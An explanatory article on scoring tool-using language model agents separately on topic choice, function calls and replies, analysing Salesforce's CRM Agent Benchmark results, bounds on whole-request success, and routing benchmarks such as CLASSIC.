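# Measuring Function-Calling Reliability in Language Model Agents: Topic Identification, Function Calls and Free-Text Replies

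## What does a tool-using agent do with a message, and why score the steps separately?

A tool-using language model agent is a program in which a language model can write text and also use outside software to look something up or change a record. Businesses use such agents to answer customers and help staff. For nearly every message, the agent has to identify the kind of request, call the right operation in the right software with the right details, and write a suitable reply. The second step is called "function calling", but all three must go well for the customer to be served.

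From a single success rate for whole conversations, a developer can see how often the agent succeeds but not what went wrong when it failed. An agent that misreads requests needs a different fix from one that reads them correctly and then looks up the wrong order, so some evaluations score each step separately.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "Where is order 1234, and can I return it?" The shop is invented, but the steps follow two real systems, the interface in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* and Salesforce's agent-building platform, Agentforce. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to handle sales, customer service and the related records.

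The agent begins by choosing a topic: a category of work, such as order status or technical support, usually with its own instructions and its own set of permitted operations. Salesforce's *Discover the Atlas Reasoning Engine* likens a topic to a job description for that moment. To make the choice, the model receives the conversation so far plus the name and a short description of every topic, and it outputs the one that fits best. It gets nothing else about the topics at this stage. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product directors at Salesforce, point out that rewriting a topic's detailed instructions therefore has no effect on which messages land there. A hidden "off topic" category catches whatever fits nowhere. (Since April 2026 Salesforce has called topics "subagents", without changing how they work. Its published scores use the older word.)

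The sample message is a little awkward because it contains two requests. In Kharrat and van Leuken's layout for a customer-service agent, order status belongs to an order-management topic and returns belong to an exchange topic, and the model can pick only one topic at a time. A sample topic in Salesforce's *Legacy Guide*, which covers an older version of the platform, includes both order status and return policy. This example assumes the shop has a single "orders" topic like the one in the guide.

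Once the model has picked that topic, the topic's functions become available. A function, or tool, is an operation in outside software that the agent can request. The model works from the function's schema, a machine-readable description that gives its name, its purpose, and its arguments (the values that the caller has to pass to it) with their types. Here is a schema for looking up an order, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

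```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "The order number."}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The orders topic also has a function named check_return, which takes an order number and an order date and applies the shop's rule against returns more than 30 days after the order. The rule comes from a code example in the *Legacy Guide*.

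With the message, the topic's instructions and the schemas in front of it, the model outputs a function call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1234"}}
```

The model itself runs nothing. The shop's application reads the call, does the lookup, and sends the result back to the model as more text:

```json
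{"status": "shipped", "order_date": "2026-11-20", "delivery_date": "2026-12-07"}
```

The model now has the order date it needs for the second function, so it calls check_return with "1234" and "2026-11-20". The result shows that the customer can return the order until 20 December. Agentforce repeats this loop until the model judges the request complete, finds no other suitable function, or hits the cap on model calls.

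The last step is the free-text reply that the customer reads, such as "Order 1234 has shipped and should arrive on 7 December. You can return it until 20 December." The reply can also be a question. In an example from Kharrat and van Leuken, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch, but the lookup shows that this customer bought two, so the agent should ask which one they mean.

### How one step fails while the others look fine

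To score any of this, testers need a reference, meaning the topic, call, reply or final state that they count as correct. For the sample message, the reference would be the orders topic, the two calls with their exact arguments, and a reply that gives both dates correctly. An early mistake usually makes the later steps score badly against the reference too, even though those steps can look sound when checked only against what the agent had in front of it at the time.

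The model might pick the wrong topic, such as "product support", where the only function searches help articles. It could then send a sensible search about tracking and returns, find the right articles, and explain accurately how customers can follow a parcel and that the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The call would be valid and every sentence in the reply true, but the customer still wouldn't know where order 1234 is.

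The model might also pick the right topic and function but pass "1243", which is not the order number the customer typed. The value still fits the schema because it is a string in the correct field. OpenAI's "strict" setting would allow this call, since it makes calls adhere to the schema but doesn't check the number against the customer's message. If an order 1243 exists, the agent will report its delivery date in a fluent reply that matches the returned record, so checking the reply against that record would not reveal the error.

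A reply can also be wrong when every earlier step was right. After both calls succeed, the agent might wrongly say that 7 December is the last day for returns, or answer only the delivery question. Checking the shop's database wouldn't reveal either error, because looking up an order doesn't change the database.

These failures need different fixes. When an agent keeps choosing the wrong topic, Salesforce tells builders to check the topics' names and descriptions first. For bad calls, OpenAI recommends writing clearer function descriptions, offering fewer functions at once, and not asking the model for values the application already has. The shop could apply the last recommendation by having its own code supply the order date to check_return, so the model could no longer get it wrong.

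The three jobs are not fully independent, though. In the product-support case, the agent could not make the correct call because get_order belonged to a topic it had not chosen. A tester scoring function calls must either count this as a second error or give the agent the correct topic and then see what it does. These two policies can produce quite different function-call scores for the same agent.

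### Where the division comes from

Engineers split the work this way well before one model could do all of it. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the standard industrial design, found in platforms such as Rasa, Dialogflow and IBM Watson. A language-understanding component turned "I need a taxi to the station" into an intent (book a taxi) and an entity (destination: station). A dialogue manager then started a booking and asked for missing details, such as the time and pick-up point. These fields are called slots, and filling them was most of the work. A language-generation component wrote the system's replies.

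Developers designed, trained and evaluated each component separately, according to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019). They measured understanding by, for example, the share of sentences with the correct intent and the rate of slots that the system had added, dropped or swapped. They measured generation by whether the sentence carried the right content and how well it read. But errors grew as they passed from one module to the next, and a change to one module forced changes in all the modules after it. Scoring the system as a whole also made it hard to tell which module deserved the credit or the blame, which the survey calls a credit assignment problem.

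Partly for these reasons, researchers were by then moving to systems trained as a single neural network. This removed the hand-built connections between modules, but it didn't help testers find which step had caused an error. It probably made that harder, since a single network need not produce any intermediate output for them to inspect.

Function calls gave testers something to inspect again. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treated dialogue state tracking, the older task of keeping track of what the user wants, as writing a function call. Each domain of conversation, such as hotels or trains, became a function, and each slot became an argument. At each turn, the model first picked a function from a list of short descriptions, then received the full schema for that function alone, filled in the arguments,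 and wrote the response.

Their results also show that a high score on individual parts can hide frequent errors in the whole. They used MultiWOZ 2.1, a standard collection of task-oriented conversations whose test set has 1,000 dialogues. In the hotel domain, GPT-4 scored about 85 out of 100 on individual slots (by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong slots), but it had every slot right at only 45 percent of turns. The second figure is closer to what a customer would notice, because one wrong date makes the whole booking wrong.

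The old modules and the new jobs don't match exactly when it comes to topics. Agentforce makes a separate request to the model for the topic, so the choice is recorded and testers can score it. Plain function calling has no such step, so a topic score makes sense only for agents that have topics. In plain function calling, the developer can offer the model every function at once (OpenAI suggests fewer than 20), and choosing a function takes the place of choosing a topic.

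### Three scores or seven tasks

Salesforce applied the three-way division to a public comparison of models for CRM work. Its undated article *How to Fast-Track Your AI Use Cases for CRM* builds an agent's accuracy from three submetrics. The first, topic classification, measures how correctly the agent places the question in its context. The second measures how carefully it calls the right function to complete an action, such as updating the status of a support ticket. The third measures the quality of the response to the user, which can be an answer or a clarifying question. Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *ActionStudio*, call this test the CRM Agent Benchmark and describe it as proprietary, with several hundred real CRM data points and expert assessments. All but one of the 14 models in their comparison scored higher on topic classification than on function calls.

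The function-call score has to cover a lot of ground. A wrong function, a missing argument, a wrong value and a correct call at the wrong moment can all lower it. Researchers at IBM had already cut the job more finely. Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Granite-Function Calling Model*, trained a model of 20 billion parameters on seven tasks, which look like this when applied to the shop:

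| Task | What the model must produce | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Function name detection | The names of all the functions needed, without arguments | get_order, check_return |
| Parameter-value pair detection | The arguments whose values appear in the conversation | order number: 1234 |
| Next-best function | One name, given the functions already called | check_return, after get_order |
| Function chaining | Several complete calls in sequence | Look up order 1234, then search the returns policy |
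| Parallel functions | Several calls to the same function | Look up orders 1234 and 1235 |
| Nested function calling | Calls in which one result becomes the next argument | The order date from get_order goes into check_return |
| Response generation | The reply in ordinary language | "Order 1234 has shipped..." |

The list doesn't include choosing a topic, and Salesforce covers six of the seven tasks with a single score. IBM's work also has a direct connection to the older systems. Much of its training data was reworked from dialogue datasets, including MultiWOZ, and the paper uses "slot", "parameter" and "argument" as synonyms.

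These were training tasks, but Abdelaziz and colleagues kept part of the division in testing, scoring function names and arguments separately on four public test collections. All nine models they compared averaged lower on arguments. Their own model reached an F1 of 0.87 for names and 0.59 for arguments, and the best of the nine, Cohere's Command-R, reached 0.88 and 0.62. Part of the gap may arise because a model that names the wrong function will usually get the arguments wrong too. The figures date from mid-2024 and are weak evidence about current models. A single combined score would have hidden that these models usually chose the right function but made more errors in its arguments.

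Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, divide the steps further, separating the decision to call a function from the choice of function, and the names of the arguments from their values. Finer scores locate a fault more precisely, but someone has to write a reference answer for every piece, and for business conversations that person is often an expert whose time is expensive. Three scores seem a reasonable compromise for a company choosing between models, though a team trying to fix its function calls will want more.

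### Fixed conversations and simulated customers

Any of these steps can be scored with two kinds of test. A turn-level test fixes the conversation so far and scores only the agent's next step. For example, testers supply the customer's message and the result of get_order, then check whether the agent calls check_return with the right date. Every agent faces the same history, so a wrong step can't be the result of an agent's earlier mistake, and the test is easy to repeat. But it doesn't show how an agent handles its own mistakes, such as whether it would recover after the customer objected that it had looked up the wrong order. In a simulated-user test, a second model plays the customer and responds to what the agent actually said, so errors can accumulate or be corrected over a whole conversation. This is a better indication of whether the customer gets served in the end, but two runs of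 the same case may take different paths, and a failure at the sixth turn may have started at the second. The simulated customer may also behave unlike a real one. Deriu and colleagues describe a 2009 comparison in which researchers ran a rule-based simulation of people using a smart-home system alongside a study with real users. The simulation did not always reproduce the absolute figures and was rather poor at predicting what a user would do next, but it led to the same conclusions about which version of the system worked better and for whom.

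## What did Salesforce find when it scored the three parts separately?

On Salesforce's CRM Agent Benchmark, nearly every model almost always chose the right topic, but accuracy on function calls ranged from 18 percent for the worst of the 14 models to 83 percent for the best. Scores for replies fell between those for topics and function calls. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the benchmark to test models they had trained. They published the scores in a preprint in March 2025 and again, unchanged, in a peer-reviewed version that November.

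Salesforce gave each model three accuracy scores and used their unweighted average as the headline figure. That average is a poor estimate of how often an agent would get a whole request right.

### The test and its namesakes

The benchmark grew out of an earlier Salesforce project that did not test agents. *Creating the World’s First LLM Benchmark for CRM* describes how 15 models produced summaries, emails, suggested replies and record updates for 11 sales and service uses. Employees of Salesforce and its customers rated the outputs from 1 (very poor) to 4 (very good) on whether they were factual, followed instructions, kept to the point and covered everything relevant. Salesforce listed function calling as future work. It later added an "Agent" option to the project's public dashboard, with separate measures of topic, function call and reply.

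Salesforce says the agent test included "tens of thousands of evaluation points by domain experts", while Zhang and colleagues mention several hundred data points. Both numbers can be right, because testing 14 models on 300 customer messages and giving each response three scores would produce 12,600 judgements.

Several Salesforce tests have similar names. The OECD's *Agentic Benchmark for CRM* is a catalogue entry for Salesforce's dashboard, which also compares models on cost, speed, trust and safety, and sustainability. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) presents a different, public Salesforce test with 555 multi-turn tasks. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two more: CRMAgentBench, which has 97 full conversations, and CRM Bench, which is internal to Salesforce. Of these later tests, only CRM Bench uses the same three scores as the CRM Agent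 Benchmark.

### The scores

Here are eight of the 14 models, in order of their average. A score of 1.00 means that the model got everything right.

| Model | Average | Topic | Function call | Free-text reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-Llama-3.3-70B (Salesforce) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
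| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The model at the top is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B after further training by Salesforce. (The peer-reviewed version changes the prefix "xLAM" to "ActionStudio", but the model has the same scores.)

The models in this table are too old for it to guide a choice of model today. The newest one from outside Salesforce, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The table is still useful for seeing how the three scores relate, because few other published comparisons give all three.

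Across all 14 models, the mean score was 0.96 for topics, 0.79 for replies and 0.60 for function calls. Twelve of the models scored lowest on function calls. The exceptions were DeepSeek-R1, which did worst on topics, and Mixtral-8x22B, which did worst on replies.

Topic accuracy did little to separate the models, since 13 of them scored between 0.94 and 1.00. It was also a weak guide to how well a model did the rest of the job. Mistral-7B, the smallest model in the comparison, scored 0.99 on topics and 0.19 on function calls. In the invented shop, an agent like that would nearly always recognise a question about an order but get the lookup wrong about four times in five.

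### What the average leaves out

GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same average, 0.83 and 0.84, and the gap comes from rounding, because their three published scores add up to the same total. But out of every 100 calls and 100 replies, Llama would get 12 more calls right and GPT-4-turbo would write 12 more good replies. A shop whose agent mostly changes addresses and issues refunds would probably prefer Llama, while GPT-4-turbo would have been the better choice for an agent that mostly explained policies already in its instructions.

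Topics also make up a third of the average, so a model that gets nearly all of them right has almost 0.33 before its function calls and replies are counted. This is how Mistral-12B reached 0.61 despite getting fewer than one function call in five right. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the model did its job more often than not.

DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite profile. It had the lowest topic score of all 14 models and the highest scores for both calls and replies. Its average of 0.86 put it just behind the leader. A developer who knew only the average might have tried to improve its function calls, when the topic names and descriptions would have been a better place to start.

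The average can also hide a large change. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x22B, meaning they trained it further, on records of agents at work. They did this once with the raw records and once with records they had filtered. In the filter, a language model rated each record after seeing a few examples of common failures, and fixed rules caught missing calls, wrong function names, wrong arguments and invented actions. The peer-reviewed version adds a model trained on records from an older cleaning pipeline called AgentOhana.

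| Mixtral-8x22B | Average | Topic | Function call | Free-text reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Trained on raw records | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Trained on AgentOhana records | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Trained on filtered records | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Training on raw records made the model's function calls 21 points worse and its replies 15 points better. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average moved by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as worse than the baseline, which is true of the average and the function calls but not of the replies.

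Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in the raw data. The model probably learned both bad calls and good prose from raw records that contained the two together. Training on the filtered records improved both calls and replies, which supports this explanation. The filter seems to have worked fairly well. When the team had outside annotators check its decisions to keep or remove 150 records, the annotators agreed with 85 percent of them.

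Training on the AgentOhana records raised the average by 0.06, and the whole gain came from replies. The function-call score barely changed, and topic accuracy fell by eight points. Zhang and colleagues write that this model lags behind theirs "on every metric", but in their table it scores 0.84 for replies and theirs scores 0.82. A gap that small could easily be chance with a few hundred examples, so it would be fairer to call the two models level on replies.

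### The same three scores in 2026

More recent figures come from CRM Bench, which Chen and colleagues used to test Koa. Salesforce made Koa by further training Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3-Super-120B on simulated business conversations. They describe CRM Bench as a single-turn test, meaning that the model responds to one message rather than managing a whole conversation. Its questions may differ from those in the 2025 test, and scores from the two are not strictly comparable.

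| Model | Average | Topic | Function call | Free-text reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Koa | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Topic accuracy is again close to perfect for every model. Function calls are still harder, though the lowest score here is far above the lowest in 2025. GPT-4.1 ties for the best score on function calls but trails far behind on replies. GPT-5.5 gets slightly fewer calls right than GPT-4.1, but its average is nine points higher, entirely because its replies are much better.

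Gains and losses also partly cancelled out during Koa's own development. From the untrained Nemotron to the finished Koa, the average rose only three points, from 0.84 to 0.87, as function calls rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and replies fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Oddly, about half of each change came after training, when Salesforce compressed the model by storing its internal numbers in eight bits instead of 16, so that it needs less memory to run. The call score was 0.78 before compression and 0.845 after it, while the reply score went from 0.82 to 0.782.

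About half of the improvement in function calls appeared after compression, a step meant only to save money. Chen and colleagues say that compression left the overall results comparable, which is true of the average, as it moved only from 0.86 to 0.87. Salesforce tuned the compression on data from its own business use, which may have favoured function calls over prose. Some of the shift may also be chance. A company that had tested the model only before compression would have been wrong about which part of the job the compressed model did better.

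### From three scores to one whole request

A customer who writes "Where is order 1234, and can I return it?" needs the agent to get the topic, the calls and the reply right. The chance of all three is a product:

P(all three right) = P(topic right) × P(call right, given the right topic) × P(reply right, given the right topic and call)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any agent, but the published scores may not be the conditional probabilities in the formula. The middle term is the agent's success rate on calls among requests where it chose the right topic. The published score may instead cover all requests, including those where it chose the wrong topic.

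The simplest way around this is to assume that the three kinds of error are independent, so that a wrong topic makes a wrong call no more or less likely. We can then use the published scores in the formula. For Salesforce's top model, this gives 0.98 × 0.79 × 0.83 = 0.64, while the average of the three scores is 0.87. A manager who read that average as "the agent handles 87 percent of requests" would expect 23 more successes in every 100 requests than this estimate gives.

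Independence is a strong assumption, but the share of requests with all three parts right can be bounded without it. If 100 requests were each scored on all three parts, the top model would get the topic wrong in 2, the call wrong in 21 and the reply wrong in 17, for a total of 40 errors. If no two errors fall on the same request, 40 requests fail and 60 succeed. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the topic and reply errors all fall within the 21 requests with a bad call, and 79 succeed. The true rate must therefore lie between 0.60 and 0.79, which is below the average of 0.87.

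The same reasoning works for any three scores. The share of requests a model completes can't be higher than its lowest score, because a request succeeds only if all three parts do. The share can't be lower than the sum of the three scores minus 2, or zero if that is negative. The sum is 2 or less when the average is two-thirds or less, so a model with such an average might in principle complete no requests. Two of the 14 models had averages in that range.

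GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3.3-70B have the same floor, 0.51, because their scores have the same total. Function calls are each model's lowest score and set its ceiling, which is 0.60 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B, so even perfect replies could not have raised GPT-4-turbo above 0.60. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, training Mixtral on raw records would have lowered its rate of fully successful requests from 0.38 to 0.32, a loss of about one in every six or seven. The average of its three scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.72.

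A real agent's position between the floor and the ceiling depends on how much its errors overlap. They probably overlap a fair amount, since confusing messages cause trouble at every step and a failed lookup leaves the agent with nothing useful to tell the customer. The overlap also depends on the scoring rules. When an agent accurately reports the wrong order, its reply counts as a second error only if the grader compares it with the customer's real order and not just with the returned record.

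Chen and colleagues give a real example of this from another internal test, which scores only function calls. They report how often a model chose the right function, how often its arguments were right, and how often both were right, so the limits can be compared with the actual figure. People labelled one set of examples, and several language models judged the other, which was synthetic.

On the human-labelled set, GPT-4.1 got function names right 96.3 percent of the time and arguments right 78.2 percent. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would have got both right about 75.3 percent of the time. It actually did so 78.2 percent of the time, the highest possible figure given its argument score, which means that every call with the wrong function also counted as having wrong arguments. On the synthetic set, it got names right 93.7 percent of the time, arguments 95.4 percent and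 both 89.7 percent. The last figure is very close to the 89.4 percent expected if the errors were independent, and well below the highest possible figure of 93.7 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the two sets were marked differently. On the synthetic set, GPT-4.1 scored higher on arguments than on function names, so the judges must sometimes have accepted arguments attached to the wrong function. On the human-labelled set, no model scored higher on arguments than on function names, and six of the nine models had identical argument and joint scores, as would happen if a wrong name automatically made the arguments wrong. The agent's behaviour may have been much the same on both sets, but multiplying the name and argument scores gives nearly the right joint score on the synthetic set and too low a score on the human-labelled set.

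The floor, the ceiling and the product all assume that the three CRM Agent Benchmark scores cover the same requests, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they do. The scores may not, because in a single-turn test such as CRM Bench, the model often takes just one step, either a call or a reply. If the older benchmark works the same way, some messages count towards the call score and others towards the reply score, and few if any have a result for all three parts. The figure of 0.64 would then be a rough estimate for an imagined request that needs every step, and the range from 0.60 to 0.79 would no longer be guaranteed.

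Alternatively, Salesforce may have given each model the correct topic before scoring its call, and the correct call and its result before scoring its reply. The published scores would then be close to the "given" terms in the chain rule, and their product would be a good estimate even if errors clustered on the same requests. The estimate would not be exact, because the call score would still include the few messages where the agent would have chosen the wrong topic on its own, and those may be harder than average.

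### What Salesforce has not published

Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark in a single paragraph. They don't publish the messages, the number of topics, the rules for deciding whether a call matches its reference, or how choosing the wrong topic affected a model's other scores. Each omission makes the results harder to interpret.

How impressive a topic score is depends on how many topics the model has to choose from and how similar they are. A score of 0.98 would be strong with 30 overlapping topics but unremarkable with three very different ones, where a model could get a third of the answers right by guessing.

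The matching rules could account for some of the worst function-call scores. Zhang and colleagues also ran their models on NexusRaven, a public function-calling test with 318 examples and 65 functions. There, they used software to clean up untidy output before checking it, and they scored only whether the model named the right functions. Mistral-12B reached an F1 of 0.92 on NexusRaven, compared with 0.77 for Mixtral-8x22B. On the CRM Agent Benchmark, Mixtral scored higher for function calls, at 0.65 compared with 0.18 for Mistral-12B.

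So Mistral-12B could usually pick the right function from a list. Its call score may have been only 0.18 because it filled in the arguments badly, replied with text when it should have made a call, or wrote reasonable calls in a format that Salesforce's scoring software rejected. Further training on Salesforce's filtered records raised that score to 0.64 and its NexusRaven score only from 0.92 to 0.95, which would fit any of these explanations. A developer would need to know which one was true, because a formatting problem might take an afternoon to fix.

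If we again assume that all three scores cover the same 100 requests, Salesforce can't have marked every later step wrong whenever the topic was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong topic in 18 requests but wrote a bad reply in only 6, so at least 12 good replies followed a wrong topic. Salesforce may have supplied the correct topic before going on, or the experts may have accepted any good reply, however the agent arrived at it. Alternatively, the three scores may cover different messages.

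The reply score is also hard to interpret. Salesforce rates accuracy on its dashboard out of four, treats three as the pass mark and says that most models fall short of it as agents. Zhang and colleagues report fractions between 0 and 1, so an accuracy of 0.83 might mean that experts rated 83 percent of the replies "good" or better, or it might be an average rating on a different scale. People also disagree about what a good reply is. In the earlier benchmark without agents, Salesforce found that two raters agreed on whether a suggested customer-service reply was good or bad only 62 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for summaries of calls. If the experts on the agent test disagreed as often, a difference of a few points between two models' reply scores would mean very little.

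Salesforce also had a stake in the outcome. It owned the test and had trained five of the 14 models, including the one with the best average. In its own guide for customers, it named its xLAM as the only accurate low-cost model for agents. Zhang and colleagues say that they trained only on public datasets and used no customer data, so the models should not have seen the test's real CRM examples in training. Salesforce could still have tried several mixtures of training data and kept whichever scored best on the test, which it could run at any time. There is no evidence that it did, and DeepSeek-R1 beat every Salesforce model on both calls and replies. But Salesforce's lead on the average was a single point, 0.87 to 0.86, and outsiders can't rerun the test.

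## How is choosing the right topic measured, and when is it hard?

Choosing a topic is a classification task in which the agent puts each message into one of a fixed set of categories. On the CRM Agent Benchmark, 13 of the 14 models chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time, but on a collection of real workplace conversations, the best model did so only 76.1 percent of the time. Some of that difference comes from what each score counts, but more of it probably comes from differences in the messages and the list of choices.

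### What the scores count

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the agent sends to the right topic. Suppose the invented shop now has three topics: orders, product support and account security. Testers label 1,000 messages, including 40 that no topic covers, such as job applications. A confusion matrix compares the correct topic (rows) with the agent's choice (columns):

| Correct topic | Orders | Product support | Account security | Off topic | Recall | F1 |
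|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders (600) | 597 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 99.5% | 0.99 |
| Product support (350) | 2 | 347 | 0 | 1 | 99.1% | 0.99 |
| Account security (10) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Off topic (40) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 35 | 87.5% | 0.90 |

The agent gets 980 messages right, so its accuracy is 98 percent. But it misses nine of the ten customers who write in because someone has broken into their account. A message like "someone bought a laptop on my account" looks a lot like a question about an order. The topic is so rare that these errors barely affect the agent's accuracy.

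Recall, the share of a topic's messages that the agent sends there, shows the problem. F1 also falls when the agent sends messages to a topic by mistake. For one topic, F1 is twice the number of correct choices, divided by the number of messages that belong there plus the number the agent sent there. For account security that is 2 × 1 / (10 + 1), or 0.18. Macro-averaged F1, here 0.76, is the plain average of the topics' F1 scores, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one.

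Testers need two figures for out-of-scope messages, the ones that no topic covers. This agent detects 35 of the 40, a rate of 87.5 percent, and wrongly rejects three of the other 960 messages as out of scope. The detection rate means little without the second figure, because an agent that labelled every message out of scope would detect all 40.

A score of 0.98 on the CRM Agent Benchmark could hide the same weakness. On a test of 300 messages, it would mean six errors, and all six could fall on one rare topic. Salesforce did not publish the recall for each topic, which would show whether errors are concentrated in this way. As a rule of thumb, Kharrat and van Leuken advise builders to use no more than ten topics, with clearly different descriptions. If the benchmark follows that advice, it tests models under conditions meant to make choosing a topic easy.

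### Real conversations and 423 workflows

Wornow, Garodia and colleagues (2025), in *Top of the CLASS*, built a harder test, called CLASSIC, from 2,133 real conversations between users and chatbots in seven business domains, including IT, HR, banking and healthcare. The model reads a user's message and must choose the right workflow to trigger. There are 423 workflows, or about 60 per domain. The best model's overall accuracy was 76.1 percent.

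The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from roughly the same generation as those on the CRM Agent Benchmark. The gap between the two results is therefore more likely to come from differences between the tests than between the models. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

Company-specific language is one likely cause of the difficulty. Aisera's *Top of the CLASS*, a web page from the company that led the study, gives the example of a user asking "What does Error 5 mean?" The answer depends on the product, and a general model has no way of knowing it. Aisera reports that domain-specific agents reached 82.7 percent on the IT conversations, ahead of agents built directly on general models. This result fits the explanation, but Aisera sells domain-specific agents and so has a commercial interest in it.

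A single accuracy figure can't show whether errors come from company language, vague messages or a long list of similar choices. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) separates some of these causes by varying the length of the list. It uses the catalogue of a working office assistant, which has 584 functions in 110 bundles. Each bundle covers one product, such as Gmail or Jira, so it works much like a topic.

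When a request named the tool ("send a Gmail"), F1 stayed above 90 percent however many bundles were listed, so a long list is not hard in itself. When a request described only the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"), GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58 percent with ten bundles to 42 percent with all 110. It fell by 15 points on a fixed set of 731 such requests, so the drop came from the longer list, not from harder requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started higher, at 66 percent, and fell to 46.

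These F1 scores make the assistant look worse than it would seem to users. If Gmail and Outlook are both acceptable, a model that picks only Gmail loses recall, even though the user may be happy with that choice. By a looser measure, GPT-5.4 found at least one acceptable function for 69 percent of requests with the full catalogue.

Overlap between choices also causes errors. GPT-5.4 gave a specific request to a general-purpose agent in 19 percent of its choices from the full catalogue. *Skill++* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a growing library of skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. Similar, generic and duplicate skills accounted for 70 percent of the routing errors.

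Requests from real users were even harder. With the full catalogue, GPT-5.4's F1 was 28 percent on 1,435 requests from the assistant's actual traffic and 42 percent on requests written by another model. Gillespie and Perry attribute the difference to misspellings, fragments and ambiguous intent. The three linguists who labelled the real requests often disagreed about which function was best, but for 94 percent of requests there was at least one function that all three considered valid. A test that accepts only one answer per message will mark some reasonable choices wrong, which may account for part of CLASSIC's missing 24 points.

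A person who gets a vague message would usually ask the customer what they meant. Microsoft's *Follow topic authoring best practices* suggests handling such messages with a catch-all topic that asks clarifying questions before redirecting the customer. A test that requires a workflow for every message gives no credit for asking a clarifying question.

Some businesses have only a few workflows to choose from, rather than hundreds. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service router in production with just seven labels. CLASSIC probably makes choosing the right topic look harder than it is for a narrow agent like that one.

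### Messages that don't fit one topic

All the scores so far assume that each message has one correct topic. In Kharrat and van Leuken's layout, "Where is order 1234, and can I return it?" needs both order management and exchange, so the reference answer has to be a set of topics. Testers can count how often the agent chooses exactly that set (exact match) or measure the share of the needed topics that it includes (coverage). An agent that chooses only order management gets 50 percent coverage and no exact match.

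*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) shows how many of the needed agents a router can miss when it may choose only one per question. The 120 test questions needed 277 specialised agents in total. A router with this limit covered a third of them, and even perfect choices would have covered only 43 percent. A router that could choose several agents matched the full set needed on 94 percent of the questions. Almost all the questions needed several agents, so the gap would be much smaller in ordinary traffic.

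Exact matching can also count a sensible answer as wrong. Bala and Shah (2026), in *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems*, tested routers on 3,000 real chatbot prompts with 12 available agents. GPT-4o chose exactly the reference set for 19 percent of the test prompts, while a small classifier trained on 2,400 labelled examples did so for 73 percent. But the reference sets were produced by fixed rules, based partly on cues in the wording. The classifier could learn those rules from its examples, while GPT-4o saw no examples. Bala and Shah note that different businesses may reasonably divide the same request differently, so some of the GPT-4o answers counted as wrong were probably reasonable divisions of the work.

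Customers also change the subject mid-conversation. Agentforce chooses a topic again at every message, so it has a chance to follow them. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) spliced unrelated conversations together to test whether models detect such changes. The model had to classify each user turn as starting a new topic or continuing the old one, and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. Most turns continue the old topic, so a model that never detected a change could still have high accuracy. The paper therefore reports a separate F1 score for each kind of turn.

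On a dataset of everyday chat, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.81 for detecting new topics, but at every change it listed earlier turns as still relevant. In the shop, an agent like that might move correctly from orders to product support but then search for help with the wrong product, because it still treated the old order as relevant. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation.

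*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) used simulated customers who switch goals partway through a conversation. On airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged the new goal without handing the customer to a human in 92.2 percent of cases, compared with 79.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an agent can acknowledge a request to change a flight and then fail to change it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest task score of the three, at 70 percent compared with 60 percent for GPT-4o.

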